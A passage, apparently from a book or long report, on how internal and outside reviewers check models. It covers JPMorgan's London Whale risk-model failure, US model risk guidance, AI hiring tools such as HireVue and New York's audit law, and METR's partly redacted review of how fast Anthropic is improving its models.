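(2.2 − 2.0) ÷ 4.2 = 4.8%

The sum of two numbers is twice their average, so the error halved every movement it affected. Anyone who checked one line with a calculator would have seen the mistake.

The task force did not establish whether this error was the reason the VaR halved on 30 January. It could not tell when the error entered the spreadsheet, whether it affected every instrument or exactly how much it lowered the total. The model had other faults that also lowered the VaR. Some of the contracts rarely traded, so the data showed the same price for days at a time, and the model treated the unchanged prices as a lack of risk.

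Back-testing could have exposed the understatement even if nobody had opened the spreadsheet. If daily gains and losses follow a bell curve and the VaR is half what it should be, losses will exceed the VaR on about 20 days in 100 instead of 5. A reviewer would start to see the difference within two months.

But the test requires accurate loss figures, and the traders had started to understate those too. If dealers will buy a contract at 98 and sell it at 102, many firms value it at 100. Iksil's junior colleague instead recorded whichever end of the range made the portfolio look better. Zeissler and colleagues report that the office's valuation group and the bank's controller reviewed these values and did not object. The bank later cut its reported first-quarter revenue by $660 million.

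### Warnings that managers could read

The faulty model arguably mattered less than managers' refusal to act on plain warnings. The Senate investigators counted more than 330 breaches of the office's risk limits and advisory levels in the first four months of 2012. One limit capped the portfolio's loss if the cost of protection moved by a hundredth of a percentage point. By April the portfolio had exceeded that limit by more than 1,000%.

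Another measure estimated losses over a whole year under extreme conditions. In late February, it put the possible loss at $6.3 billion, very close to the final figure. A senior risk manager in the office wrote that the numbers looked "like garbage".

The VaR figure could not have given such a warning even if it had been correct. The old model's $132 million was an estimate for one day. Banks often convert a one-day figure to a longer period by multiplying it by the square root of the number of days, which for 200 trading days gives about $1.9 billion. This rule assumes that the bank's own trades do not move the market. But other investors knew what JPMorgan had to get rid of, and they traded against it as it did so. Within days of the bank's announcement, when Dimon was blaming the model, David Adler argued in *J.P. Morgan’s Trading Debacle* (2012) that VaR had many flaws but might not have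 caused the loss.

Keeping the old model might not have stopped the traders either. They had already exceeded the limit under that model, and senior managers had responded by raising the limit.

Some of the difficulty was real, though. The portfolio combined thousands of offsetting bets on different groups of companies over different periods, and people could reasonably disagree about how to add them up. The traders argued that the limit they had broken by 1,000% was a poor measure for such a portfolio because it did not properly account for the differences between contracts. Their argument had some merit. But whenever a measure gave an alarming result, a specialist could explain why it did not apply, and few of the people listening could tell whether the objection was sound or merely convenient. This is a form of conceptual novelty, because although each measure was standard, the bank had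 not settled which one suited a position of this kind and size.

*A whale in shallow waters* (Valérian, 2017) describes the case as an organisational catastrophe in which the bank took on risk while believing that it was carrying out an innovative and profitable hedging strategy. This account fits the evidence better than the idea that everyone knew the danger and ignored it. Managers had enough information to stop the trades in February, but they also had a flattering explanation for each warning and a new model whose results supported those explanations.

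One limit did work, the one on how much the portfolio would lose if the cost of protection on every contract rose by a tenth, for example from 2.0% to 2.2%. The portfolio breached it on 22 March. Ina Drew, who ran the office, learned of the breach the next day and ordered the traders to stop trading. Zeissler and colleagues say this was the only risk limit the office's managers heeded.

### The people who were meant to object

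The office had its own risk managers, but some of them did not feel independent enough to challenge its practices, according to CFO magazine's account of the task force's findings. The office's risk committee seldom met, and the chief risk officer, appointed in early 2012, was still learning the job while the traders were building the position.

Senior managers did not make up for this. Metrick (2019) reports in *JPMorgan Chase London Whale D* that the task force concluded they gave the office less scrutiny than the businesses that served clients, even though the office managed $350 billion. The office had also made money every year and sounded careful, so nobody had much reason to question it. The bank's first public account of its investigation, *CIO Task Force Update* (JPMorgan Chase, 2012), acknowledged that scrutiny had not kept pace with what the office was doing.

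In 2012 the three members of the board's risk committee were the president of a museum, the chief executive of an industrial manufacturer and the head of a family investment firm. Shareholders re-elected all three in May 2013, each with less than 60% of the vote, and two of them resigned that July. A former banker on the committee would have received the same reassuring reports. The board's own review, summarised in JPMorgan Chase's *Form 8-K* (2013), recommended clearer presentations, regular reporting on models and broken limits, and risk specialists in the internal audit department. It also recommended that the committee approve any decision to hire or fire the chief risk officer, which would make it harder for a chief executive to remove one who raises objections.

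### What the regulator and investors saw

Outsiders had less information. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, had staff working inside JPMorgan, but the Senate investigators found that the bank left data on the portfolio out of its regular reports. The OCC did not ask for the missing data. It also did not follow up when the bank told it in January that a new model would sharply reduce the Chief Investment Office's VaR. The OCC learned how large the positions were from newspaper stories on 6 April.

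Investors learned of the model change even later. In mid-April the bank reported that the office's average VaR in the first quarter was $67 million, without mentioning the switch, and Dimon dismissed the press reports as a "tempest in a teapot". On 10 May the bank went back to the old model and restated the figure as $129 million. Until then, outside analysts had no way to discover that the old model would have produced a figure nearly twice as large.

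American and British regulators fined JPMorgan a total of $1.02 billion in 2013. Better Markets' *JPMorgan Switches Risk Model Again After Whale Loss* (2013) records that by April 2013 the bank was using at least its fourth model for the portfolio since January 2012. Frequent changes of model make it hard to compare one quarter's risk with the next unless the bank publishes figures from both the old and new models for a while, though such changes don't prove manipulation.

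### Model risk management

Model risk management is the banks' term for checking their own formulas. For fifteen years the main American text on it was SR 11-7, a letter the Federal Reserve and the OCC issued in April 2011. It defined model risk as the possible harm from decisions based on models that are wrong or misused.

Under the guidance, a bank was expected to keep an inventory of all its models, recording each one's purpose and when it was last checked. Each model needed documentation detailed enough for someone new to it to understand how it worked, what it assumed and where it failed. People who had not built the model and did not stand to gain from it had to validate it by examining whether its design made sense, confirming that staff were running it as intended, and comparing its forecasts with what happened. The checks had to continue after approval because markets and customers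 change.

Banks also had to do this for models they bought. SR 11-7 said that vendors may keep their code secret, and advised banks to ask for the vendor's test results and then test the product on their own data. A hospital following the same advice would have tested Epic's sepsis model before turning on the alerts.

The central idea of SR 11-7 was effective challenge, meaning critical analysis by objective, informed people who can identify a model's limits and get them fixed. Reviewers need the competence to understand the model, an incentive to look for faults, and enough influence that the model's owner has to respond.

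JPMorgan's review took place nine months after regulators issued this letter, and the bank had most of the arrangements the letter described. Its reviewers were competent enough to see that manual spreadsheets were dangerous. They had less influence, as they approved the model on the strength of a promise that nobody made the office keep. The incentives also favoured approval, because a delay would have annoyed powerful colleagues at once, while a bad approval might never come to light.

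If approval had expired after 30 days without the promised automation, the office would have had a reason to finish the work. It would have been harder to write a rule for spotting a self-serving technical argument. That takes a reviewer who knows the field as well as the traders do and whose career does not depend on them, and such people are expensive and rare. Technical teams can bamboozle reviewers as well as the superiors Grindrod mentioned.

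### The guidance of 2026

On 17 April 2026 the Federal Reserve, the OCC and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) replaced SR 11-7. The new text, circulated with the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), is aimed mainly at banks with more than $30 billion in assets. Smaller banks are to consider whether their models are numerous or complex enough for it to be relevant.

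Much of the older approach remains. Patomak's *Banking Regulators Replace Comprehensive Model Risk Management Guidance with Risk-Based Approach* lists development, validation, monitoring, inventories and governance as surviving parts, and a summary in RegAlert's *Interagency Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) includes "effective independent challenge" and oversight of outside vendors. But regulators now expect a bank to match the amount of checking to its size and to the complexity and importance of each model.

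The consequences of not following the guidance have also changed. The FDIC stated that the guidance sets no enforceable standards and that "non-compliance will not result in supervisory criticism", as RegReport's *Banking regulators revise model risk management guidance, rescind previous* (2026) noted. Supervisors can still act if poor control of models leads to unsafe practices or breaks a law, according to KPMG's *Model Risk Management* (2026).

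There is a reasonable argument for this change. A validation team that must document every minor spreadsheet at length has less time for the few models that could ruin the bank, and JPMorgan's loss showed that a review process does not guarantee a good review. But the change probably weakens reviewers inside banks. A validator who wanted to delay a model could once warn that examiners would object if the bank went ahead. That warning gave influence to someone who might otherwise have little, and it is now harder to use until something has gone badly wrong.

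The guidance covers older kinds of AI model, such as a set of decision trees that predicts default. It expressly excludes generative AI, which produces text or other content, and agentic AI, which carries out tasks with some independence. A bank that uses a language model to summarise loan applications therefore cannot use the guidance to decide how to validate it, although the bank still has a general duty to operate safely. The agencies said in April that they planned to ask for information about banks' use of AI, including generative and agentic AI.

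Part of the difficulty with generative AI is again conceptual. Reviewers can count how often a loss exceeded its VaR because the estimate and the loss are both numbers. A summary of a loan file can be accurate in every sentence and still omit the fact that matters, and banks have no standard back-test for such omissions. This is a good reason to write separate guidance, but until then the exclusion leaves validators without any agreed guidance for the systems they know least about.

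The agencies also withdrew the OCC's 1997 guidance for examining credit scoring models, according to Orrick's *Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management Guidance for Banks* (2026). Lenders' scoring models that do not use generative AI now fall under the general model risk guidance.

### Internal review outside banking

Most companies that use data science have never had anything like SR 11-7. Some have set up data ethics programmes instead. For *Business Data Ethics* (2020), Dennis Hirsch and colleagues interviewed managers of such programmes and the lawyers and consultants who advised them. The managers generally said their work went beyond what the law required, because the law had not kept up with what analytics could do. They wanted to protect the company's reputation, head off regulation and satisfy their own employees. Many of them relied on intuitive tests, such as how customers would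 react if they found out about a project.

A test like that would catch some problems that a bank's validators would miss. The invented lender's steadiness score might be rejected at a meeting where someone asked how borrowers would feel about it. But the same meeting would probably have approved Epic's sepsis alarm, because catching sepsis early is an uncontroversial goal, and it would not have found JPMorgan's spreadsheet error. The research also focuses on companies committed enough to have a programme and relies mostly on managers' accounts of their own work, so it is better evidence of what these programmes try to do than of how often they stop a bad project.

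Axon, which makes Tasers and police body cameras, had an ethics board of outside experts. In 2019 the board advised against putting face recognition on the cameras, and the company agreed not to sell it for the time being. In 2022 a majority of the board opposed even a limited trial of drones armed with Tasers. Soon afterwards, following a school shooting in Texas, Axon announced that it would develop such drones anyway. Nine of the twelve board members resigned, and the company paused the project. The members knew enough to object and, as outsiders, had little to lose by it. But they had little formal influence, and they got the pause by resigning publicly, which an ordinary employee on an internal committee can rarely do.

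Company boards seldom have much technical knowledge. Peter Weill and colleagues at MIT searched the biographies of directors of American listed companies for signs of experience with digital business (*It Pays to Have a Digitally Savvy Board*, 2019). Among companies with revenues above $1 billion, 24% had at least three directors with such experience, the number the researchers thought necessary to make a difference. Those companies also grew faster and earned more, but successful companies may find it easier to attract such directors. The measure is also generous, because a director who has run an online shop could count as experienced without being able to question a validation report.

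Staff lower down often see problems first. For *It's about Power* (2023), David Widder and colleagues surveyed 115 people who work on software and interviewed 21 about ethical concerns they had had at work. The concerns ranged from individual bugs to whether their industry should exist. Many had recognised a problem but could not get it fixed, because they feared for their jobs or visas, or because the company rewarded something else. People with ethical concerns are more likely to volunteer for such a study, so the results do not show how common these experiences are. But they suggest that training engineers to spot ethical problems will achieve little where the engineers cannot act on them.

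*Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* (2023), by Sanna Ali and colleagues, reports similar difficulties among technology workers whose official job is to put their companies' AI principles into practice. These workers struggled to get attention when a product launch was near and to compete with goals that the company could measure. Frequent reorganisations broke up the relationships they relied on, and many felt that they were taking a personal risk whenever they objected. JPMorgan's risk managers could at least point to a number and a limit, but an ethics specialist who thinks that a product treats people unfairly often has neither and must first persuade colleagues that there is something to measure.

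## Scoring job applicants by video and personality, and New York City's audit law

An applicant uploads a résumé or answers questions alone in front of a webcam, and hiring software scores them for qualities such as adaptability, dependability or dominance. Employers use the scores to decide whom to interview. But neither the applicants nor most employers can easily find out whether the scores measure those qualities, or anything else that matters for the job.

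HireVue, based in Salt Lake City, is one of the best known of these vendors. By early 2021 it had hosted more than 19 million video interviews for over 700 customers, according to Maurer's *HireVue Discontinues Facial Analysis Screening* (2021). Fortune's *HireVue drops facial monitoring amid A.I. algorithm audit* (2021) reported that only about 20% of its customers used the automated scoring. The rest had people watch the videos.

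### How an interview becomes a score

Researchers writing for Brookings examined the public statements of 18 vendors and found that they rarely disclose how their scoring works. But academics have built similar systems and published how they work. *Automated Video Interview Personality Assessments* (Hickman, Bosch and colleagues, 2021) describes a study that recorded mock interviews with more than 1,000 students and online workers. Software transcribed each interview and counted the kinds of words the person used. It also measured the pitch and loudness of the voice, the position of the head and the strength of 19 facial movements. A learning program then looked for the combination of these features that best predicted a personality rating, such as how extraverted the person was.

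HireVue's newer formulas use only the words in applicants' answers. *Psychometric Properties of Automated Video Interview Competency Assessments*, by Liff, Mondragon and colleagues, explains how the company built them. Four of the five authors worked for HireVue. Some inputs record whether a particular word occurs in an answer. Another 768 come from a language model that takes context into account, so "green" is represented differently in "green car" and "green policy". Each formula combines these inputs in a regression with a penalty on large weights, much like Epic's first sepsis model.

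The formula learns to imitate human raters. HireVue trained 30 people to rate recorded answers from one to five on a competency such as adaptability, with at least two people rating each answer. The program adjusted the formula's weights to bring its scores as close as possible to the average rating. A penalty also discouraged score gaps between men and women, between age groups and between racial groups. Increasing this penalty narrows the gaps but makes the scores follow the raters less closely, so two psychologists chose a compromise.

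### What would show that a score is valid

A psychological test is reliable if it gives the same person about the same result each time they take it. Psychologists usually measure this with a correlation, which is 1 when two sets of scores line up perfectly and 0 when they are unrelated. *An External Stability Audit Framework to Test the Validity of Personality Prediction* (Rhea, Markey and colleagues, 2022) cites a standard textbook that recommends a reliability of at least 0.90, and preferably 0.95, for decisions about individuals. Reliability is necessary but not enough. For example, a tape measure gives very consistent results, but height is a poor guide to how well someone will handle an angry customer.

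A test is valid if it measures what it is supposed to measure. The journalist Hilke Schellmann, who worked with Rhea, found an obvious failure in a phone interview program, which scored candidates for English competence even when they spoke only German or Chinese. For an employer, the most important evidence of validity is whether people with higher scores later do the job better.

Some evidence supports HireVue's formulas. When applicants took a second interview on the same competency, about six weeks later on average, their two scores correlated at 0.72. That is well below the textbook minimum for reliability, though people naturally give different answers the second time. The scores correlated at 0.66 with the human ratings they were designed to reproduce. Across five organisations and 1,124 workers, their correlation with job performance averaged 0.24.

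A correlation of 0.24 is weak but not worthless. If scores and performance both follow bell curves, about 58% of people with above-average scores will be above-average workers, compared with 50% if the employer ignored the scores. The performance measures were also crude, which may have made the formulas look worse than they are. At one company, supervisors rated maintenance workers on a single question with three possible answers.

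HireVue advertises correlations of 0.25 to 0.49 between its interview scores and job-related outcomes. The average correlation in the published paper is just below that range. Liff and colleagues offer anonymised numerical data on request but keep the full list of questions, the transcripts and the videos secret. A critic could therefore check their statistics but not whether the human raters judged the answers sensibly.

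Personality scores are harder to validate because specialists disagree about what to compare them with. Hickman and colleagues tried two common standards, people's own answers to a questionnaire and the impressions of observers who watched their interviews. The two standards correlated only weakly with each other, at 0.33 for extraversion and 0.09 for conscientiousness. Software trained on the observers' impressions had an average correlation of 0.40 with those impressions, while software trained on people's own answers had an average correlation of 0.12 with those answers. When the assessment was repeated, the new scores from both kinds of software correlated at about 0.5 with the first ones.

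The software probably matched the observers better because it worked from the same videos. Such a formula measures the impression an applicant makes on camera, which may be useful for a sales job but isn't the same as measuring the applicant's character.

Personality tests are about a century old, and psychologists have long argued about them. A 1965 review found little evidence that they predicted job performance. Inferring personality from a face, a transcript or a résumé is conceptually new, and so is combining the results into a quality such as "employability", for which there is no established test.

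### HireVue stops scoring faces

In November 2019 the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC) filed a complaint about HireVue with the Federal Trade Commission, which polices unfair and deceptive business practices. According to EPIC's *In re HireVue*, HireVue promised to reveal applicants' "cognitive ability", "psychological traits" and "emotional intelligence", and based 10% to 30% of a score on facial expressions. Applicants could not see their scores or the factors behind them. EPIC argued that the algorithms were secret and unproven, and that in some cases even HireVue did not know how they worked. HireVue also claimed not to use facial recognition, which EPIC called deceptive because the commission's definition of that term covers software that reads expressions.

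HireVue hired O'Neil Risk Consulting and Algorithmic Auditing (ORCAA), a firm led by the mathematician Cathy O'Neil, to audit one of its products in the spring of 2020. ORCAA's *Description of Algorithmic Audit* (2020) covers a ready-made assessment for early-career applicants, including recent graduates. The assessment used video answers and psychometric games to score applicants on eight competencies. The highest-ranked applicants went on to an interview, the lowest-ranked were rejected, and a person reviewed those in between.

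ORCAA asked HireVue's staff, a client, a fairness researcher and groups representing minority and neuro-atypical applicants how the software could fail them. The exercise exposed at least one problem. HireVue set aside about 5% of videos for human review because they contained too little to score, and the rate differed between ethnic groups. The main cause was very short answers such as "I don't know", which minority applicants gave more often. HireVue began scoring short answers automatically, which closed the gap in human review rates. The audit report gives no figures on whether this improved minority applicants' chances of getting a job.

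ORCAA concluded that the assessments "work as advertised with regard to fairness and bias issues", but its audit left out HireVue's custom assessments, which predicted outcomes such as an applicant's future sales. The audit checked whether scores matched those of trained raters or existing psychological tests, but not whether high scorers did better work. ORCAA also relied on HireVue's statement that it had made the promised fixes. HireVue sought a separate outside evaluation of validity, according to HR Brew's *What does an audit for bias in automated hiring tech really mean* (2022).

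Brookings' *Auditing employment algorithms for discrimination* says that ORCAA saw only HireVue's documents and did not analyse its data or test its models. It also accuses HireVue of misrepresenting the audit. In *Industry leadership*, HireVue's chief data scientist, Zuloaga (2021), called the audited product a "representative" ready-made assessment, although ORCAA had warned that this use of the product was not necessarily common or representative of HireVue's business.

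A company can commission a more thorough audit than this. Pymetrics, another vendor, gave researchers at Northeastern University its data and source code. They examined seven models without telling the company beforehand what they would look for, and kept the right to publish. Pymetrics paid them through a grant before it knew the results, so they had less reason to please the company. But their audit was about discrimination, and they did not disclose specific bias figures for the finished models.

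In January 2021, HireVue announced the audit and the end of its facial analysis together. It had stopped building the feature into new assessments in March 2020 and was removing it from older ones as they came up for annual review. EPIC (2021) noted that the company acknowledged the public outcry. HireVue attributed the decision mainly to its own research, which found that for most jobs visual features correlated far more weakly with performance than language did, and added little to what language contributed.

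HireVue was probably the only party that could have discovered that applicants' facial expressions contributed little to predicting job performance. Testing whether smiles predict good work requires thousands of videos and later records of how the same people performed, and neither the applicants nor EPIC had these. Until HireVue made the discovery, employers had been using scores based partly on facial expressions.

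### The same person in two file formats

Rhea and colleagues found a way to test personality scores without first deciding what personality is. If a score measures a lasting trait, it should stay roughly the same when something irrelevant changes. They applied this test to Humantic AI and Crystal, two products that infer personality from a résumé or a LinkedIn profile. Both rate applicants on DiSC, a commercial scheme with four traits: dominance, influence, steadiness and conscientiousness. DiSC's own website advises against using it to screen job applicants.

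The researchers bought subscriptions to both products for about $3,000 in total. Between November 2020 and September 2021 they submitted material from 94 graduate students, mostly résumés and LinkedIn profiles. They had each person scored twice with one thing changed, then calculated the correlation between the two sets of scores for each trait. The table shows the lowest and highest correlations. The textbook minimum is 0.90.

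| What changed | Crystal | Humantic AI |
|---|---|---|
| File format of the résumé | 0.82 to 0.92 | 0.98 to 1.00 |
| LinkedIn link added to the résumé | Not tested | 0.08 to 0.69 |
| LinkedIn profile instead of the résumé | 0.23 to 0.53 | −0.31 to 0.30 |
| Same résumé scored a month later | 1.00 | 0.96 to 1.00 |
| LinkedIn profile scored 7 to 10 months later | 0.53 to 0.87 | 0.23 to 0.77 |

Crystal gave two students a steadiness score of about 30 out of 100 when it read their résumés as plain text, and about 60 when it read them as PDFs. Two other students scored roughly half as high with a PDF as with plain text. An employer that interviewed only the steadiest applicants could have rejected any of the four because of the file format.

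Humantic AI handled different formats well, but adding a LinkedIn link to a résumé changed its scores drastically. The researchers found that whenever a document contained such a link, the program took information from LinkedIn and stored the connection between the LinkedIn profile and any email address in the document. When they later submitted a page containing only the email address, the program returned the same personality profile.

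Some of the differences in the table may have causes other than the tools themselves. Students could have updated their LinkedIn profiles in the months between tests. The résumés with and without a LinkedIn link were also scored about four months apart, but Humantic AI's scores for an unchanged résumé barely changed over a month, so the delay is unlikely to explain a correlation as low as 0.08. In the comparison of résumés with LinkedIn profiles, Humantic AI's figures cover only the 27 students whose résumés did not mention LinkedIn. All the students came from technical fields, so the results might differ for nurses or salespeople.

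A program that gives one person two very different scores must be wrong at least once, so these tests can reveal errors, though passing them would not have shown that the scores were valid, because a stable score can still be meaningless. The researchers could find such errors without a formula, hiring records or a theory of dominance, and any customer could have tried the file-format test on a few employees' résumés before buying. Rhea and colleagues quote a warning from psychologists that new hiring tools "often bamboozle recruiters".

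The vendors' own evidence was thin. Humantic AI reported accuracy of "between 80-100%" without explaining what it counted as accurate. Crystal claimed 80%, based partly on ratings by its users. But people often accept a vague or flattering description of their personality as accurate, so such ratings are weak evidence.

### Are human interviewers better?

Vendors can fairly reply that interviews by people are unreliable too. Liff and colleagues cite research in which people were interviewed twice, a year apart, and their scores correlated at only 0.26 to 0.30. In other research, scores from interviewers who met an applicant separately correlated at 0.44, compared with 0.74 for interviewers on the same panel. HireVue's 0.72 looks good beside these figures, although its applicants waited about six weeks between interviews rather than a year.

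Human interviewers also discriminate. Brookings cites an analysis of 28 studies that found no change in hiring discrimination against African Americans over 25 years. ORCAA adds that an auditor can at least compare a documented model with its specification, which is much harder with a manager's private judgement.

People may still be slightly better at predicting job performance if they use structured interviews, in which they ask every applicant the same questions and mark the answers on a fixed scale. Ratings from such interviews have an average correlation of 0.32 with job performance, against 0.24 for HireVue's formulas. By the same bell-curve calculation as before, about 60% of applicants with above-average interview ratings would be above-average workers, compared with 58% of those with above-average HireVue scores. However, the two averages come from different studies, and none of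 HireVue's five organisations had human raters score the same interviews.

So an employer may lose little accuracy by using the software, and it saves a lot of time: if a person needs half an hour to rate each interview, scoring 25,000 applicants by software saves 12,500 hours. This argument is convincing for a vendor that has published evidence of validity, especially if the employer would otherwise rely on casual interviews, but it is much weaker for a product whose scores depend on the file format. A flaw in a popular formula can also affect the same person's applications to several employers, whereas an interviewer's prejudice affects applicants to only one.

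### New York's impact ratio

New York City's *Local Law 144 of 2021, Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2021) took effect in July 2023. It bars employers from using an automated employment decision tool unless an independent auditor has tested it for bias within the past year. Employers must also publish a summary of the results and notify applicants.

These audits centre on the impact ratio. An auditor calculates the share of each group that the tool selects and divides it by the share for the group with the highest share. If a tool selects 30% of women and 50% of men, the impact ratio for women is 0.30 ÷ 0.50 = 0.6. Under a long-standing American rule of thumb, a ratio below 0.8 suggests discrimination. Auditors must calculate ratios by sex, by race and ethnicity, and for combinations such as Hispanic women.

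An impact ratio measures disparity between groups, but not whether a tool selects people who can do the job. Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply for a job, and 40 people in each group would do it well. A perfect tool would select those 80 people. A lottery that picked 40 men and 40 women at random would find only about 32 good workers. Both have an impact ratio of 1.0, so a vendor could sell the lottery as a measure of "leadership potential" and the audit would show no disparity between men and women.

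Under federal discrimination guidelines adopted in 1978, employers generally do not have to prove that a selection method is valid unless it puts a protected group at a disadvantage. HireVue's policy is not to release an assessment when there is clear evidence of such a disadvantage. This is good for applicants, but a vendor that eliminates a disparity also removes the main legal reason to show that its scores predict anything.

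The ratio can miss disparities too. Many tools score applicants without selecting anyone, so auditors compare the share of each group that scored above the median for all applicants. Filippi, Zannone and colleagues (2023) show in *Local Law 144* that this calculation can underestimate bias. Suppose 50 of the 100 men and 50 of the 100 women score above the median, which gives a ratio of 1.0. The employer would still interview no women if it interviewed only the 20 highest scorers and all of them were men.

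New York City's audit rules leave many decisions to the auditor. According to *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024), they do not specify how an auditor should get access to the system, or whether to examine the tool alone or the hiring process around it. Two auditors could therefore follow the rules and reach different results for the same employer.

Auditors also need to know applicants' sex and race, which companies often don't record. In *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems* (2025), Galdon Clavell and González Sendino, who built software for these audits at the firm Eticas, include data reliability among the problems that lawmakers should address. HireVue lacked this information for the interviews it used to build its formulas, so it had another program guess each applicant's sex, race and age from video stills. In an earlier test, that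 program got race right 87% of the time. HireVue was still using faces to check its scores for bias after it had stopped using them to score applicants.

### When employers decide that the law does not apply

Local Law 144 does not require employers to act on a bad ratio, according to *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions* (2024). Employers also decide for themselves whether the law covers them. Under the city's rules, the law applies only if an employer relies on a tool's output alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or lets it overrule other conclusions.

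Suppose an employer bases 40% of its decision on a video score, 30% on the résumé and 30% on a written test. The law applies because the video score counts most. If the employer weights all three equally, the law no longer applies, although applicants face the same software and nearly the same odds. Nobody outside the company can see which weights it uses.

*Null Compliance* (2024), by Lucas Wright and colleagues, reports that 155 student investigators checked 391 employers and found that 18 had published an audit and 13 had published a notice to applicants. The 373 employers that had not published an audit may have been breaking the law, may not have used an automated hiring tool, or may have decided that theirs was exempt. The researchers could not tell these cases apart, so the study does not show how many employers broke the law.

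Nearly all the published audits reported impact ratios above 0.8, but an employer with a worse result could have concluded that the law did not apply and left its audit unpublished. The published ratios are therefore a poor guide to hiring software in general.

The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection enforces the law. In a December 2025 audit, New York State's comptroller, Thomas DiNapoli, called its enforcement "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). RiskTemplate's *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026) reports that the comptroller's staff reviewed 32 companies and found 17 potential violations, where the department had found one.

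The department had particular difficulty when employers disclosed nothing, according to the comptroller's newsletter, which 100 Percent Bronx (2025) republished. Applicants often did not know that software had screened them, so they had no reason to complain. A regulator that relies on complaints and published notices will mostly find employers that have tried to comply.

Timko and Schmidt report in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that the department agreed to adopt most of the comptroller's recommendations. They work for DCI Consulting, which HireVue hired in 2023 to audit its algorithms for bias, and which stands to gain from stricter enforcement. The law's requirements seem not to have changed, since *Designing for Ethical AI* described the same ones in August 2026, along with a $500 penalty for a first violation. Better enforcement should make more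 audits public, but they will still contain impact ratios and no evidence that the scores predict good work.

### What lawsuits can force into the open

An applicant who wants to see more than a published ratio may have to sue. But to start a discrimination case, they need some sign of discrimination, and the vendor and the employer hold most of the evidence. *Hiring Fairly in the Age of Algorithms* (Costa, Cheung and Langenkamp, 2020) calls this problem a transparency gap and proposes a law requiring employers to publish reports on their hiring algorithms. Its example is an experimental Amazon program that marked down résumés containing the word "women's". The public learned about the program only because Reuters found out.

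Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40, had very little inside information when he sued the software company Workday in 2023. He had applied unsuccessfully for more than 100 jobs at companies that used its platform. One rejection arrived at 1.50 a.m., less than an hour after he had applied, which suggested that no person had read his application. In July 2024 a federal judge in California ruled that Workday could be liable as an agent of the employers. In May 2025 she let other applicants aged 40 and over join his age discrimination claim.

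Those rulings allow the plaintiffs to seek documents and data about tools that many employers use. An applicant suing one employer would struggle to get this material. The rulings did not decide whether Workday's software discriminates. In July 2025 the judge also ordered Workday to identify customers that had turned on certain AI features. Companies usually hand over sensitive material under a protective order, so the public may learn little from it, especially if the case settles.

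In January 2026 two job seekers in California brought a different kind of claim against Eightfold, whose software ranks applicants. They argue that its assessments are consumer reports under the Fair Credit Reporting Act, a federal law from 1970. If a court agrees, an employer would have to give applicants a copy of the report before rejecting them because of it, and applicants could dispute errors without first showing discrimination.

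Even if the applicants win, they might not learn how the scoring works. The act gives people a general right to see their files but exempts risk scores and other predictors, and Eightfold could try to rely on that exemption. If that succeeded, applicants could correct a wrong entry but not find out how much it had counted against them, much like SCHUFA's customers after the German ruling of 2014.

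## What AI developers withhold from outside reviewers

Companies that build the most capable AI models have begun to let outside reviewers study internal records, but they still control what the reviewers may publish. Rejected job applicants have to sue to see records of this kind. In November 2026 METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley that tests such models, reported on how fast Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, was improving its AI. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most useful from the published report.

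AI companies use their current models to help build the next ones. If this speeds up research, better models arrive sooner and may speed it up further, a process called recursive self-improvement. Regulators would then have less and less time to examine each generation of models before the next appeared.

### Eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR's team worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026, with the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the team held about fifteen interviews and reviewed data on test scores, computing power, headcount and employees' use of AI. Some of the scores were for models Anthropic had not released. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of AI models, mostly for analysing the data.

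Brinsa (2026) explains in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that METR kept sole control of its methods and conclusions. METR did not ask to try the unreleased models and was not offered them, so its findings depend on the records and on interviews with staff.

Anthropic could turn down individual requests, and METR had no legal power to insist. Midway through the review, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between safety work and making models more capable. In a separate case in September, the company refused access altogether, declining to submit its latest model to a British AI safety institute for testing, according to Ruberry (2026) in *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns*.

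Most of the METR team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. This conclusion covers well-specified tasks, which have a clear goal and a result that someone can grade. METR added that it would not have been surprised if the figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times as fast.

### How METR measured the speed-up

The main public evidence comes from Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines a model's results on many standard tests into one score. METR compared how quickly the scores rose before and after October 2025. For example, if a company's best score rose by 10 points in one year and 19 in the next, progress in the second year would be 1.9 times as fast.

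METR's estimate for Anthropic was also 1.9, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. But that interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score, not the uncertainty from the choice of which models to include or the assumptions behind the index.

One of those assumptions concerns how the difficulty of the test questions is distributed. Unlike a kilogram, a point on the index has no natural size, so nobody can look up whether the step from 110 to 111 is as large as the step from 100 to 101. In the example, suppose each point above 110 represents only 58% as much improvement as a point below 110. The second year's gain is then worth 11 points instead of 19, and the speed-up falls from 1.9 to 1.1.

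When METR varied such choices, its own estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9, and most of the alternatives fitted the data about equally well. When it included models from all developers, it got 1.4. METR suggested that this figure was lower because the index may have understated how good Anthropic's earlier models were, or because Anthropic may tune its models to the tests less than other companies do.

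The tests are also becoming less informative, because once two models both answer nearly every question correctly, a test can't show how much better one of them is. Anthropic's best task-based tests had reached this point by August, according to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). Two weeks after its assessment, METR reached a similar view of publicly available models in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), which warns that the abilities most relevant to AI research are getting harder to measure.

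### Several meanings of "twice as fast"

Even a perfect capability index would not settle how much AI speeds up research, because people use that phrase for different quantities. The published figures for Anthropic include these:

| What the figure describes | Estimate |
|---|---|
| Growth in Anthropic's index scores, compared with before October 2025 | 1.9 times |
| The same comparison under other assumptions | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
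| The comparison with all developers' models included | 1.4 times |
| METR's overall judgement about well-specified tasks | About 2 times |
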